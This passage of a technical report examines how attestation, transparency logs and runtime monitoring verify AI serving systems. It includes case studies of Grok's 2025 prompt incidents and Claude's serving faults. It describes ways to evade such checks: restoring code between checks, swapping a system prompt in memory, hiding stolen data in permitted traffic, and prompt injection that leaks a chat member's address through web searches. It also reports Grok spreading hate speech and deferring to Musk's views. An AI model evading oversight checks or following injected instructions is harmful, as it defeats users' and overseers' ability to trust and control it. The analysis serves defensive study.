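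Apple limits what such updates can do by forbidding any mechanism that would widen privileged access at runtime, such as one that loads more software. A setting can still choose among behaviors already in the approved software. For example, if a setting turned a filter on or off, a researcher could find the code for both cases in the published image but would not know which one applied at a given time unless the node had also attested the setting.

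### What Meta's hashes of private files reveal

Meta divides the files its service loads into auditable and private artifacts. Binaries, revocation lists and the identities of authorized host machines are auditable, meaning eligible researchers can get them and test them in near-production conditions. Models and system prompts are private, but Meta says it keeps no code, binaries or executables private.

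Private artifacts still go into Cloudflare's log as hashes. Each kind of file has its own namespace, a labeled section of the log, and the white paper lists 12 of them. The phone's policy specifies which namespaces a server must present proofs from. A server that loads an unlogged prompt should fail the check, even though nobody outside Meta can read the logged prompts. Meta promises more here than Apple does in its posts.

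WhatsApp can produce a report, off by default, that contains the attestation and the hashes of the files the server loaded. Users can compare these hashes. If two people find the same hash for a file, their servers had the same file, barring the renaming trick that Trail of Bits found for folders of prompts. The comparison matters because a valid proof does not by itself mean that everyone gets the same prompt. A namespace may have several unexpired entries at once, and Meta runs old and new versions side by side during an update. Meta could keep two logged prompts in use for weeks, and every phone would accept both. Anonymous routing is supposed to stop Meta from choosing which user gets which prompt.

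The log also shows when something changed. If a new prompt hash appears on the day that summaries start to leave out criticism of Meta, a researcher has a reason to ask about it. If Meta later shows a prompt to a court or a regulator, they can hash it and check whether the result matches the hash Meta logged. The same check would work on a leaked copy, but only if it matched the original exactly.

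A hash doesn't show what the file contains. An outsider who sees only that the hash has changed can't distinguish a corrected comma from a new instruction to favor certain opinions. NCC Group had to read the prompts to judge them in 2025, and someone would have to read any prompt whose hash has changed since then.

### When an entry stops counting

Meta sets a different lifetime for each kind of file to keep outdated versions out of use. Models last for months because Meta updates them irregularly, while virtual machine images last for weeks.

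Meta keeps a revocation list, covering all artifacts, to block releases that turn out to be dangerous. It publishes a new list every three hours, and Cloudflare's signature on each list is valid for 24 hours. The server sends the phone a signed list, and the phone refuses to connect if any of the server's files is on it.

Under the white paper's rules, phones can keep accepting a prompt after Meta revokes it. If Cloudflare signs a list at 9:00 and Meta revokes a prompt at 10:00, the next list may come out at 12:00, but an attacker who controls a server could keep presenting the 9:00 list until 9:00 the next day. Phones would then accept the revoked prompt for up to 23 hours. This is still a large improvement on the proofs NCC Group had found, which never expired.

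A hostile host could defeat expiry dates by supplying a false time, so Meta now uses a counter in the AMD chip that the host cannot influence. Meta sets this counter at boot with an authenticated timestamp from the network. The server also compares its time with the phone's and uses the later one.

### Web search brings in text that nobody measured

Some features of Private Processing can search the web, for example to find a sports score. A model inside the TEE writes a search query from the user's prompt and the relevant conversation. The server sends the query in plain text to Meta's ordinary infrastructure, which forwards it to a search company. The results return to the TEE, where the model uses them in its answer.

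No log entry can cover those results, because nobody knows them in advance. They are *T*, the text that tools return, in the function from the first section. A false claim on a web page can make the answer false even when every hash matches. The queries go out through Meta's ordinary infrastructure, and if the results come back the same way, Meta could change them in transit.

The queries are a privacy risk too. Meta limits each query to 100 characters and each user prompt to five queries, so at most 500 characters per prompt can leave this way. That is too little for a long group chat but enough for a phone number, a diagnosis or a password. Meta does not attach the user's identity to the query, though the query's text may reveal it. Users can read the exact queries afterwards and can turn web search off.

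The white paper is inconsistent about data theft by prompt injection. Its table of threats dismisses the risk on the ground that features built on Private Processing share no data with anyone else. Yet its section on web search describes sending queries to Meta and outside companies, and explains the limit of five partly as a defense against prompt injection. The second account is more convincing, because a message in a group chat could instruct the model to put another member's address into a search, and the attested software would send it.

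### Why outsiders want to rebuild the software

A researcher who has the binary can confirm its hash and study what it does. Source code is easier to read, but reading it helps only if the binary came from that source. Researchers normally can't check this by compiling the source again, because compilers often add the date or folder names to their output, or include files in a varying order, so two honest builds of the same source have different hashes.

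A reproducible build, such as Cohere's, removes these differences. If an outsider's own build has the same hash as the entry in the log, the operator has not added anything to the binary between source and release. Cocoon, a network that runs AI models in Intel TDX virtual machines, publishes checksums and build commands so that users can build the virtual machine image themselves and check that it matches.

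Meta's software did not allow this check. Trail of Bits reported the problem as finding 18, one of the two high-severity findings that Meta only partly resolved. The rating makes sense because the service is supposed to protect users from Meta's own staff. Without a reproducible build, an employee who controls the build system could add a backdoor to clean source code, and the log would record the hash of the backdoored build. Meta's white paper lists this attack and says the company counters it by building in restricted environments, recording where each build came from and requiring more than one person to review changes, but outsiders cannot verify any of these measures.

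Apple's users can't rebuild the whole system either, because Apple releases only part of the source. But Apple publishes the binaries, so researchers can search them for backdoors, including any that the build system added.

Outsiders learn much less from rebuilding weights. Cocoon's users can package a public model, such as one from the Qwen family, and check that its hash matches the name of the packaged file. A match shows which public model the file contains, but not how the developer trained it. Repeating the training to check would be far too expensive and would rarely produce identical weights.

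| | Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Meta's Private Processing |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves the software | Apple | Meta |
| Log | Removals are detectable, according to Apple | Simple signed log at Cloudflare |
| Binaries | Open to the public | Open to eligible researchers |
| Source code | Some components, under a limited-use license | Not on the list of auditable artifacts |
| Model weights | Integrity-protected; researchers get demonstration models | Hash in the log, content private |
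| System prompts | Not mentioned in Apple's posts | Hash in the log, content private |
| Changes without a restart | Some settings and assets | No new program versions; revocation lists refresh |

### What the companies promise about the answers

Apple has five core requirements for Private Cloud Compute (PCC): it must keep no user data after a request, enforce its guarantees by technical means, give Apple staff no privileged access, prevent attackers from singling out a user, and let researchers verify all this. Meta's principles are similar but add that using the AI features must be optional. Both sets concern who can see the data and who can check the system. None of the principles guarantees that an answer will be correct, unbiased or harmless.

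Apple's rewards for researchers also focus on security. In its 2024 post, Apple offered up to $1,000,000 for a remote attack that runs arbitrary code with arbitrary privileges, and up to $100,000 for a way to run unattested code. Apple said it would consider other security problems with a significant impact, but it had no category for a model that gives dangerous medical advice.

Apple also hired an auditor. EY's *2026 Apple PCC SOC 3 Report* (2026) concludes that Apple's controls over preparing new nodes for service were effective from May 2025 to April 2026. This preparation includes comparing each node's measurements with the log before the node gets its certificate. EY gives no opinion on the performance or integrity of Apple's AI services, and Apple's system description excludes the accuracy of requests from the audit's scope. The report's terms also forbid the general public to rely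 on it.

Meta's attestation bears a little more directly on the content of answers. Its service checks summaries with a second model, and one of the 12 namespaces holds the thresholds for what Meta calls integrity checks. A matching hash shows that a server loaded a logged version of those thresholds. But Meta does not list the thresholds among its auditable artifacts, so a user can confirm that they haven't changed since last week but not that they are strict enough to stop a harmful answer.

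## Changes after the check: embedded sensors and continuous attestation

A customer can use a reproducible build and a complete log to check what software the machine loaded. An intruder may later exploit a bug to take over a running program, or someone may alter the program in memory. Load-time attestation does not detect these changes. Runtime attestation is meant to detect them and so narrow the time-of-check to time-of-use gap, which is easiest to see on a very small computer.

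### A sensor that passes every check

De Oliveira Nunes, Rattanavipanon and colleagues (2020), in *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation*, give the hypothetical example of a city whose electricity sensors report how much energy people use. Someone, say the power company, checks each sensor from a distance once a day or once per billing period. It sends a random challenge, and the sensor answers with

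$$H = \text{MAC}(K,\ \text{challenge} \parallel \text{memory})$$

A MAC, or message authentication code, is a kind of hash that only someone with the secret key *K* can compute. The memory in the formula is the sensor's entire program memory. The company has the key and a copy of the correct program, so it computes the expected value and compares it with the sensor's answer. On the sensor, the hardware lets only a fixed piece of attestation code use the key, so malware can't compute the MAC of a program that isn't in memory.

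Suppose the company checks at noon every day:

| Time | Program in memory | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 12:00 | Original | The sensor passes |
| Monday 12:05 | Altered | An attacker installs code that reports half the real consumption |
| Tuesday 11:59 | Original | The attacker's code writes the original program back |
| Tuesday 12:00 | Original | The sensor passes |

The sensor reported false numbers for almost 24 hours, yet both of its answers were correct. Tuesday's new challenge only ruled out a replayed answer, and the sensor could compute a correct new one because its memory contained the right program at noon.

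Checking at unpredictable times doesn't solve the problem either. The attestation request arrives over a network connection that the malware can monitor, so the malware can erase itself when it detects the request.

The sensor could instead measure itself very often and save the results for the company. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues calculate what this would cost. On a typical chip running at 8 MHz, measuring 4 kilobytes of memory takes 3.6 million processor cycles, or about half a second. To catch all malware, the pause between measurements has to be shorter than the fastest possible infection, including the cleanup. If that takes a million cycles, the share of time left for the sensor's real work is

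$$U < \frac{10^6}{10^6 + 3.6 \times 10^6} \approx 21.7\%$$

The sensor would spend almost 80% of its time checking itself. Even this may not be enough, because an attacker who only wants to switch something on or off may need far fewer than a million cycles.

### RATA records when the program last changed

RATA, the remedy from De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, adds a small circuit that detects every write to the program memory, whether by the processor or by the controller that can write to memory without it. At each write, the circuit stores the current time in a reserved field. Software can read this field, but any attempt to change it resets the device. The MAC also covers the field, so nobody can falsify it on the way to the company.

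The company now checks that the MAC matches the correct program together with the reported time, and that this time is earlier than *t*₀, the start of the period the company wants to know about. On Tuesday the reported time would be 11:59, when the attacker put the original program back. Erasing malware is itself a write, so the company would detect the tampering.

Cheap chips rarely have a secure clock, so a second version of RATA uses the company's challenges as timestamps. After the program changes, the circuit copies the challenge from the next authentic request into the field. Otherwise, the field keeps the old challenge. Suppose the field contains 7301, the challenge from Monday's check, and the company sends 4418 on Tuesday. If Tuesday's answer shows 7301 in the field, the program has not changed since Monday. If it shows 4418, something wrote to the program between the two checks,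 but the company does not learn exactly when.

This works only if the sensor can recognize the company's requests. Otherwise the attacker could restore the program and send the sensor a request with the number 7301, which would put the innocent value back into the field. The company must also never reuse a challenge.

De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues state their security claim as a game. The company picks *t*₀. The attacker gets full control of the sensor's software and later receives a challenge. The attacker wins if the company accepts the answer even though the program memory differed from the correct program at any moment between *t*₀ and the check. They prove that an attacker with realistic computing power has at most a negligible chance of winning. The proof assumes that VRASED, the attestation design they build on, is secure and that RATA's circuit follows its specification. They confirmed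 the second assumption with a model checker, a program that tests whether a design has stated properties in every possible state.

The circuit adds only 1.4% to the logic of the unmodified chip in the version with a clock, and less than 5% in the other version. It can also save time when nothing has changed since the last check, because the sensor can then attest the 32-byte field alone, which takes about a tenth of the cycles needed for 4 kilobytes of program.

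The guarantee applies to microcontrollers such as Texas Instruments' MSP430, on which De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues built their prototype. These chips have about 64 kilobytes of addressable memory and run one program directly, without an operating system like Linux. The guarantee assumes that the attacker does not tamper with the hardware. The proof also covers only program memory, so an attacker who corrupts the data of an unchanged program can still falsify the readings. The company learns from RATA only that the program was unchanged until the check, and an attacker may change it a minute later.

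With many devices there is a further problem, because malware can move from one to another and stay ahead of the checks. RATA's records help here too. If the company knows that device *i* was unchanged from time *aᵢ* until it requested a check at time *bᵢ*, then all the devices were in order together during the interval

$$\big(\max_i a_i,\ \min_i b_i\big)$$

provided the first time is earlier than the second. If one sensor was unchanged from 9:00 to 12:00 and another from 11:00 to 12:30, both were in order from 11:00 to 12:00. If the second sensor's record starts only at 12:10, there is no such interval, and malware could have moved from the first to the second. An AI service that runs on hundreds of servers could face the same problem if it checks them at different times.

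### What a virtual machine can report after it boots

A server that runs a language model can't adopt RATA unchanged. The circuit is useful on a sensor because the sensor's program should almost never change and the chip cannot run code stored anywhere else. A Linux server keeps loading programs, and software for running models may generate new code as it works, so the recorded time of the last code change might be only a moment ago even on a healthy server.

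TEEs for whole virtual machines therefore still depend heavily on the launch measurement, which a fresh nonce does not renew. If a virtual machine boots on 1 September and a client connects on 7 October, the client gets a new report, but the launch measurement in it is 36 days old.

Some registers, such as the RTMRs in Intel's TDX, accept later entries. AMD's SEV-SNP has no comparable registers, but operators can add a virtual TPM, and software can extend its PCRs in the same way.

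These registers share one strength with RATA's field, which is that an intruder cannot take an entry back. Suppose the kernel hashes every program file before running it. At noon an intruder starts a file *X* and five minutes later deletes it. If the register contained *R*₄ before, it now contains

$$R_5 = H(R_4 \parallel H(X))$$

and it will until the machine restarts. A check at one o'clock fails even though *X* is gone. To find out what caused the mismatch, the verifier also needs the machine's log of individual entries, because the register alone shows only that something was different.

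The virtual machine's weakness is that it relies on software to make the entry, whereas RATA's circuit detects every write, even if no program reports it. An intruder who exploits a bug in the inference server may be able to make the server's existing instructions run in a harmful order without starting a new file. There is then nothing new to measure, and the register still contains *R*₄.

### C-FLAT and the path of execution

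Programs keep addresses in memory that determine which instructions run next, for example where to continue after a subroutine ends. An attacker who can overwrite these addresses can string together fragments of the program's own code, a technique called return-oriented programming. The code itself is unchanged, so its hash still matches. *C-FLAT* (Abera, Asokan and colleagues, 2016) proposes a check for this type of attack.

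C-FLAT is a form of control-flow attestation, which records the path that execution takes through a program. It divides the program into blocks of instructions and updates a running hash each time execution leaves a block:

$$H_i = H(H_{i-1} \parallel N_i), \qquad H_0 = 0$$

Here *Nᵢ* is the number of the block. The rule is nearly the same as for a PCR, but the entries are execution steps instead of files. A protected part of the device then signs the final hash together with the verifier's nonce.

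In a simple example, block 1 of a program checks whether the user is an administrator. Execution continues with block 2 for administrators or block 3 for everyone else, and both lead to block 4. The program therefore has two legitimate final hashes, one for the path 1, 2, 4 and one for 1, 3, 4. If an attacker overwrites an address to make execution jump elsewhere, the resulting hash matches neither. If the attacker instead changes the stored answer from "not an administrator" to "administrator", the result is the legitimate hash for 1, 2, 4. The verifier can still detect this second attack if it knows that no administrator was using the device.

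The verifier must compute the legitimate hashes in advance. Loops make this hard, because without special treatment every number of repetitions gives a different hash. C-FLAT limits the number of possible hashes by treating each loop as a separate small program. Abera and colleagues tested C-FLAT on a syringe pump's control software, which has about 13,000 instructions. They do not intend it for arbitrarily complex software and describe finding all possible paths through a general program as an open problem.

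C-FLAT also does not cover attacks that change a program's data without changing its execution path. Abera and colleagues give the example of a program that reads from a buffer and sends the contents over a network. If an attacker replaces the buffer's address with that of a private key, the program follows its usual steps but sends the key.

### Successors for microcontrollers and GPUs

Recording execution slows a device down and uses memory. Many designs add custom hardware to reduce this overhead, which makes them expensive to adopt. *RunPBA* (2025) instead uses features that off-the-shelf microcontrollers already have.

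*WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) extends control-flow attestation to programs that run partly on a GPU. A GPU runs thousands of threads at once, and recording each one separately would produce an enormous log. NVIDIA's GPUs group threads into warps of 32, which normally execute the same instruction together, so WarpGuard usually needs only one entry per warp.

WarpGuard also records which GPU program the CPU launches at each point, and with how many threads. Lindenmeier and colleagues explain why this matters using the example of a robot that carries several models for different tasks. An attacker replaces the obstacle detector with another of the robot's own models, which outputs "no obstacle" for most inputs. The CPU follows its normal path and the GPU runs a genuine program without deviating from it, so only the launch record shows that the wrong model ran.

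WarpGuard was tested on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small NVIDIA computer for uses such as robots, and the tests included eight AI workloads. It detected the attacks used in the tests, with a slowdown that the paper describes as moderate. The paper assumes that the operating system, the GPU driver and NVIDIA's own software are trustworthy. This assumption is reasonable for a robot with buggy application code, but it excludes an intruder who has taken over the kernel of a cloud server.

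Ordinary attestation certifies which software is on a device but not what the device then computes. *VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) narrows this gap by using a protected part of a microcontroller to guard one complete run of a neural network. The protected part then signs a proof that the intended code and model produced the result, and includes the verifier's challenge in the proof. Some designs for AI services offer similar attestations of single answers. On the test board, the system added 0.83 milliseconds, or 0.07%, to the running time. A bug in the inference code could still let an attacker falsify a result, and Kiri and colleagues do not consider attacks that induce hardware faults.

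### Does a refusal take a different path?

Even if a data center could record a large language model's whole path of execution, the record would probably reveal very little about whether the model behaved badly. For each new token (a word or word fragment), an ordinary model performs the same matrix multiplications in the same order, whatever the text is about. A request for a bread recipe and a request for a nerve agent go through the same layers. Whether the model refuses or complies depends on the numbers those layers produce, and C-FLAT's hash covers the blocks of code that ran but not those numbers.

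WarpGuard provides some support for this. Lindenmeier and colleagues write that branches that depend on runtime values are extremely rare in GPU programs because they hurt performance, and they found none in their tests. Those tests used workloads for a small board, though, not a data center's language model.

By the same reasoning, two models with the same architecture but different weights would follow the same path. If someone retrained a model to help with nerve agents and loaded it onto the same server, a hash of the weights would reveal the change, but the path might not.

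One exception to this argument is that a record that counts loop repetitions reveals the length of the model's answer, because the model produces one token per repetition. Refusals are often short, but a harmful "yes" is short too, so length does not reliably identify a refusal. Anyone who has the answer can also see its length without attestation.

Many large models also use a mixture of experts, in which a small router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks. The path depends on the text if the software launches a separate GPU program for each selected expert, but not if one program handles all the experts and looks up the router's choices as data in a table. Even when the path shows that the twelfth token went to experts 5 and 40, someone would have to test whether this has anything to do with refusing.

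Tool calls are a much stronger exception. When a model outputs a request to send an email, ordinary software reads the request and runs the function that sends it. A record of the path could show that this function ran, and whether the function that gets the user's approval ran first. If an operator promises that its assistant never deletes a file without confirmation, the path would be evidence about the assistant's behavior. But that evidence would be incomplete. As in the private-key example, the path is the same whether the assistant emails meeting notes to a colleague or the user's password to a stranger, so someone has to read the text to judge what the assistant wrote.

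### A check every minute

The draft framework by Spina and colleagues is meant for virtual machines in TEEs, including those that run AI models. It combines three layers of evidence and keeps collecting the third while the system runs, but it does not record complete paths. The draft (version 0.9.6, May 2026) lists an open-source reference implementation as future work, so it is a specification and not yet a tested system.

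| Layer | What it should establish | Examples of evidence | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | The TEE is genuine and its firmware acceptable | Hardware report, firmware versions | Pass or fail |
| Image | The machine loaded the intended software | Hashes of containers and program files | Pass or fail |
| Runtime | The kernel is intact and programs act as expected | Kernel tables, new processes, outgoing connections | Pass, alert or fail |

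The runtime layer runs a check every 60 seconds by default. Operators can change this interval, and the organization that relies on the results should be able to demand an immediate check. An alert typically means a program has departed from its expected pattern while the operator is still working out what is normal.

A failure in any active layer fails the whole machine. If there are alerts but no failures, the overall result is an alert and the machine keeps its access. In a server with eight GPUs, one failed GPU fails the server. The machine also fails if it sends no evidence for twice the interval (two minutes by default). Otherwise an intruder could avoid a bad verdict by blocking the reports.

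Spina and colleagues recommend that a machine get the keys to its encrypted data only after it passes attestation, and lose them when it fails. They say the operator should then replace the machine rather than repair it. They also point out that a client can resume an earlier encrypted session without getting new attestation evidence. They suggest turning session resumption off, limiting it to one interval, or having the client ask for the machine's current status first.

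The one-minute check improves on the daily check of the electricity sensor more for some types of evidence than for others. The framework hashes the system call table, which the kernel uses to look up what to do when a program requests a service. If the framework takes this hash only once a minute, an intruder can change the table five seconds after one check, restore it five seconds before the next, and pass both. But monitoring code in the kernel records each new process and outgoing connection as an event, so a malicious program that runs for two seconds should still appear in the next batch of evidence. An intruder who controls the kernel may be able to disable this code, whereas no software can switch off RATA's circuit.

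The program that checks the evidence, called the appraiser, also runs inside the TEE or next to it. Sensitive data such as kernel memory contents therefore never leaves the machine, and the operator does not have to send gigabytes of evidence over the network every minute. Outsiders receive a signed verdict. Spina and colleagues acknowledge that a misconfigured appraiser could sign false passes, and they advise operators to include a hash of the appraiser's policy in the evidence.

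This helps a customer only if the policy is good. The operator of the application decides which processes and connections are normal, and the draft does not give end users access to the underlying events. The framework therefore protects users against the operator much less than it protects the operator against intruders. For example, if an AI company lists a connection to an advertising firm as normal, the machine can send data there and still pass.

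### How much a model can write between checks

Suppose a server writes 100 tokens per second in each of 200 simultaneous conversations. These are round numbers for illustration, and real speeds vary widely. In the 60 seconds between two checks it produces

$$100 \times 200 \times 60 = 1{,}200{,}000 \text{ tokens}$$

Each user can receive up to 6,000 tokens, or roughly 4,500 English words, before the next check. If an intruder also blocks the reports, the two-minute limit applies and the total across all users is 2.4 million tokens. Revoking the machine's keys afterwards does not undo the effects of what users have already read. An AI agent with access to a bank account could make a payment in far less than a minute.

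A shorter interval reduces the total in proportion, but the server would need a check every hundredth of a second to limit each user to a single unchecked token. The sensor calculation shows why checking that often is unattractive. Shortening the interval also helps only if the next check would detect the problem, and it would not detect changes to several of the things that determine a model's answers.

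The framework verifies the weights, for example, when the machine decrypts the file, but the runtime layer does not check the copy in memory afterward. An operator could add that check. If a server can hash 10 gigabytes per second, checking a 100-gigabyte model once a minute would take 10 seconds of every minute. It would still miss a change that someone made and reversed between two checks.

Weights can change in memory even if no program writes to them. In the 2025 GPUHammer attack, researchers at the University of Toronto flipped bits in the memory of an NVIDIA A6000 GPU by rapidly accessing neighboring memory. A single flipped bit could ruin an image classifier's accuracy. The decrypted file would still have passed its check, because the bits flip afterwards.

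The hashes of guardrail files have the same limit. A guardrail is a program or model that screens an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions, and the framework hashes its rules when the machine loads them. The framework also monitors the network connections and system calls of the programs that run the model. It provides less evidence about the GPU, which does most of the model's arithmetic. Spina and colleagues write that evidence such as patterns of GPU memory access depends on what manufacturers make available and has no standard yet.

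They do recognize that a model's answers can shift without any change to the code, for instance because of poisoned training data, manipulated fine-tuning or instructions hidden in a prompt. To address this, the runtime layer lets operators connect an outside tool that monitors the model's outputs for statistical drift. A future version will define what the tool should report. For now, operators have to choose the tool and decide how much drift is too much.

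### What the runtime layer misses

The runtime layer is supposed to establish whether a workload is "behaving as expected", where behavior means the program's processes, network connections and system calls. A chatbot that explains how to make a nerve agent can produce the same system calls as one that refuses, so it can pass the same check.

Spina and colleagues acknowledge other gaps. An intruder who does only what the policy allows triggers no alert. Stolen data can leave inside permitted traffic, for example in the website names that a server looks up, because the framework does not normally inspect the content of connections. Linux also has debugging features that let a privileged intruder redirect kernel functions without altering the tables that the framework hashes. The draft calls for a list of these redirections, or at least a disclosure that the implementation does not check for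 them.

Physical attacks and undiscovered side channels also remain risks. According to the draft, infrastructure attestation does not cover prompt injection or poisoned training data.

Like C-FLAT, the framework also leaves out attacks that change only data. Spina and colleagues give the example of an intruder who changes a variable that records whether a user is an administrator. A system prompt in a server's memory is also data. An intruder could replace the prompt in memory after the machine has hashed the prompt file, without starting a new process or opening a new connection. The machine could then pass in all three layers every minute while its model follows the new prompt.

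## Grok and Claude in 2025: changed behavior from prompts, code and serving faults

An AI service's answers can change even if no intruder rewrites its prompt in memory. In 2025, xAI and Anthropic each publicly blamed chatbot problems on something other than the model's weights. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, said someone had edited Grok's prompt without permission, and that an update two months later had brought back old instructions. Anthropic said three faults in the systems that run its Claude models had made some answers worse.

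None of the companies' accounts mentions attestation, so any pass or failure here is hypothetical. If each service had run in a TEE, and users' software had compared its measurements with a list of values the company had approved, the result would have depended on whether those measurements covered only the weights, the weights and code, or the prompts and settings as well.

### An unauthorized prompt at xAI

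xAI's chatbot Grok replies to people who tag it in posts on the social network X. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the bot's system prompt. The bot then brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about a baseball player's salary, a wrestling match or the many names of HBO's streaming service, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI said the edit told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and that the person responsible had got around the company's review process. In February, an xAI co-founder had blamed another unapproved edit when Grok briefly censored sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

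A check of the weights alone would have passed all morning. Checking the code too would have detected the change only if the prompt was part of the program. If the machine had hashed the prompt separately, the check would have failed because the new hash was not on the approved list, unless the person who got around the review could also add a hash to that list. In that case the check would have passed, but a transparency log would still have contained an entry from the middle of the night that nobody at xAI could explain.

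It is less clear who would have run the check. WhatsApp's app can refuse to connect to a server that fails attestation, but people who read Grok's posts on X never connect to the server that generated them. The bot would have had to sign each reply with a key bound to the attestation report, and X or its readers would have had to check the signatures.

xAI announced three remedies, which IT-Online quotes. The company would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, add checks so that employees could not change a prompt without review, and have a team watch around the clock for bad answers that automated systems miss. Only the last of these could catch a prompt that xAI had properly approved but that turned out badly.

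### Old instructions from upstream code

At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, xAI updated code upstream of the Grok bot, which added outdated instructions to the model's input. Grok then praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

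xAI looked for the cause with ablations, experiments that remove parts of a system to see which ones matter. The blogger Simon Willison (2025) reproduces its findings. xAI blamed three lines, which told Grok that it was not afraid to offend the politically correct, that it should reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and that it should reply like a human and be engaging. With these instructions, the company said, Grok put engaging the user above its core values and reinforced the hate speech already in a thread.

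According to the statement quoted in The Hill's *Grok issues apology after antisemitic posts controversy*, the root cause was "independent of the underlying language model". Gold reports in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts* that users could still talk to Grok privately while its public account was frozen, which fits this explanation. But in a 12 July post quoted in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*, Musk wrote that he had spent hours trying to fix Grok with the system prompt, and that too much "garbage" was coming in at the foundation model level.

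Both accounts may be right. The update explains why the behavior changed that night. The weights help to explain why those instructions produced praise for Hitler, when another model might have been only mildly rude. A matching hash of the weights would have supported xAI's claim that the model had not changed, but it would not have ruled out the weights as a contributing cause.

Measuring the prompt would have been harder than in May. In simplified form, the model read the text

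$$t = P \parallel D \parallel x$$

where *P* is the approved prompt, *D* the outdated instructions and *x* the user's post. If xAI had hashed only the file containing *P*, the hash would have been the same before and after the update. The hash of *t* would have changed, but it changes with every post anyway, so nobody could have had a reference value for it. The machine would have had to hash *P* and *D* together, just before adding the post.

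A hash of the code would have changed only if the upstream program ran inside the measured machine. If another server prepared the text, the TEE would have received the bad instructions as ordinary input. Even if the hash had changed, xAI released the update itself, so it would presumably have approved the new hash and the check would have passed.

xAI had promised in May to publish its prompts, but Willison points out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about political correctness was missing from the published history. xAI updated the GitHub page by hand, and he recommends updating it automatically whenever a new prompt goes live. If the service had attested to its system prompt, anyone could have hashed the published version and noticed that it did not match.

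A match would not have made the published version harmless. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that over the July 4 weekend xAI openly told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". The article came out before xAI gave its explanation, and the three lines xAI later blamed do not include this one. Whether or not the instruction contributed to Grok's behavior, xAI had approved it, so it would have passed even the widest check.

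### Three faults in how Anthropic served Claude

Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs. In August and September 2025, three faults overlapped. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives the shares of requests affected for only one of them, the routing fault.

| Fault | Start | Models | Share of requests | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | 0.8% at first; 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August | From 4 September; complete on Anthropic's own platform by 16 September |
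| Misconfigured TPU servers | 25 August | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August; Sonnet 4 until 2 September | Not given | Rolled back on 2 September |
| Compiler error in choosing tokens | 25 or 26 August (the postmortem has both dates) | Haiku 3.5; possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Not given | Rolled back for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September |

The routing fault sent some short requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming context window of a million tokens. (The context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once.) On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spreads requests across servers made the problem much worse. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first,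 so one user might get a run of poor answers while others noticed nothing. Customers who reached Claude through other companies were less affected. Misrouted requests peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google Cloud's Vertex AI.

Every server in this incident may have been running exactly what Anthropic intended. An attestation report describes a single machine, but the fault was in routing requests to the wrong machines. A client that accepted any approved configuration would have accepted both kinds of server. A client that accepted only the settings of a short-context server would have refused the misrouted connections, provided the measurement included those settings.

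The misconfigured TPU servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely fit the context. An answer to a question in English might have had a Thai greeting in the middle, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. The misconfiguration would have changed a hash of the settings on 25 August, but not a hash of the weights.

The compiler error affected how Claude's software finds the most probable tokens, which it does so that it can discard very unlikely ones before picking. The model computes probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates the program into instructions for the chip, could switch some steps to 32 bits. Two parts of the calculation could then produce different answers for which token was most probable, and the software sometimes dropped the most probable token. Anthropic noticed this in December 2024 and added a workaround.

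In August 2025 Anthropic rewrote the code to fix the mismatch and removed the workaround, which no longer seemed necessary. But the workaround had also been hiding a bug in a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens. This method returned completely wrong results for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests the chip processes together). The same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time. Anthropic has since switched to an exact method, which is slightly less efficient.

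### What each measurement would have reported

The table compares the five incidents. "Change" means a measured value would have differed from its value before the incident, or between two servers. The last column assumes the company had approved everything it released on purpose.

| Incident | Weights only | Weights and code | Prompts and settings too | Would the check have failed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
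| Grok, May | No change | No change, if the prompt was separate from the code | Change | Yes, unless the editor could also approve the new hash |
| Grok, July | No change | Change, if the measurement covered the upstream code | Change, if the machine hashed the combined instructions | Probably not |
| Claude, routing | No change | Probably no change | Change between the two kinds of server | Only for a client that expected one configuration |
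| Claude, misconfiguration | No change | No change, if the settings were separate from the code | Change | No |
| Claude, compiler error | No change | Change | Change | No |

The check of the weights would have missed all five incidents, but it would still have been useful. When a chatbot gets worse, users may suspect that the company has quietly replaced the model with a cheaper one. Anthropic wrote that it never reduces quality because of demand, the time of day or server load, and users had to trust that statement. An unchanged hash of the weights would have ruled out a swapped model, but not a change in the settings.

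Measuring more of each system would have revealed more changes, but a check fails only when a measured hash is missing from the approved list. xAI and Anthropic released most of these changes themselves without catching the faults, and they would have approved the new hashes in the same way.

Some faults can surface without a change in the faulty component. The compiler bug was already in the earlier approved version, where the workaround hid it. Rebuilding the software from source would not have exposed the bug, because an outsider using the same compiler would have produced the same faulty program with the same hash. A reviewer who read the source would have seen what looked like an improvement in precision.

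xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025. When someone asked what it thought about a topic, it sometimes searched for what Musk or xAI had said in order to align itself with the company. No faulty update caused this flaw. According to the statement Willison quotes, the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion, but it knew who had made it. xAI added a line to the prompt that requires independent analysis. A hash of the prompt would have matched the approved value for as long as the problem lasted, and would have changed when xAI addressed it.

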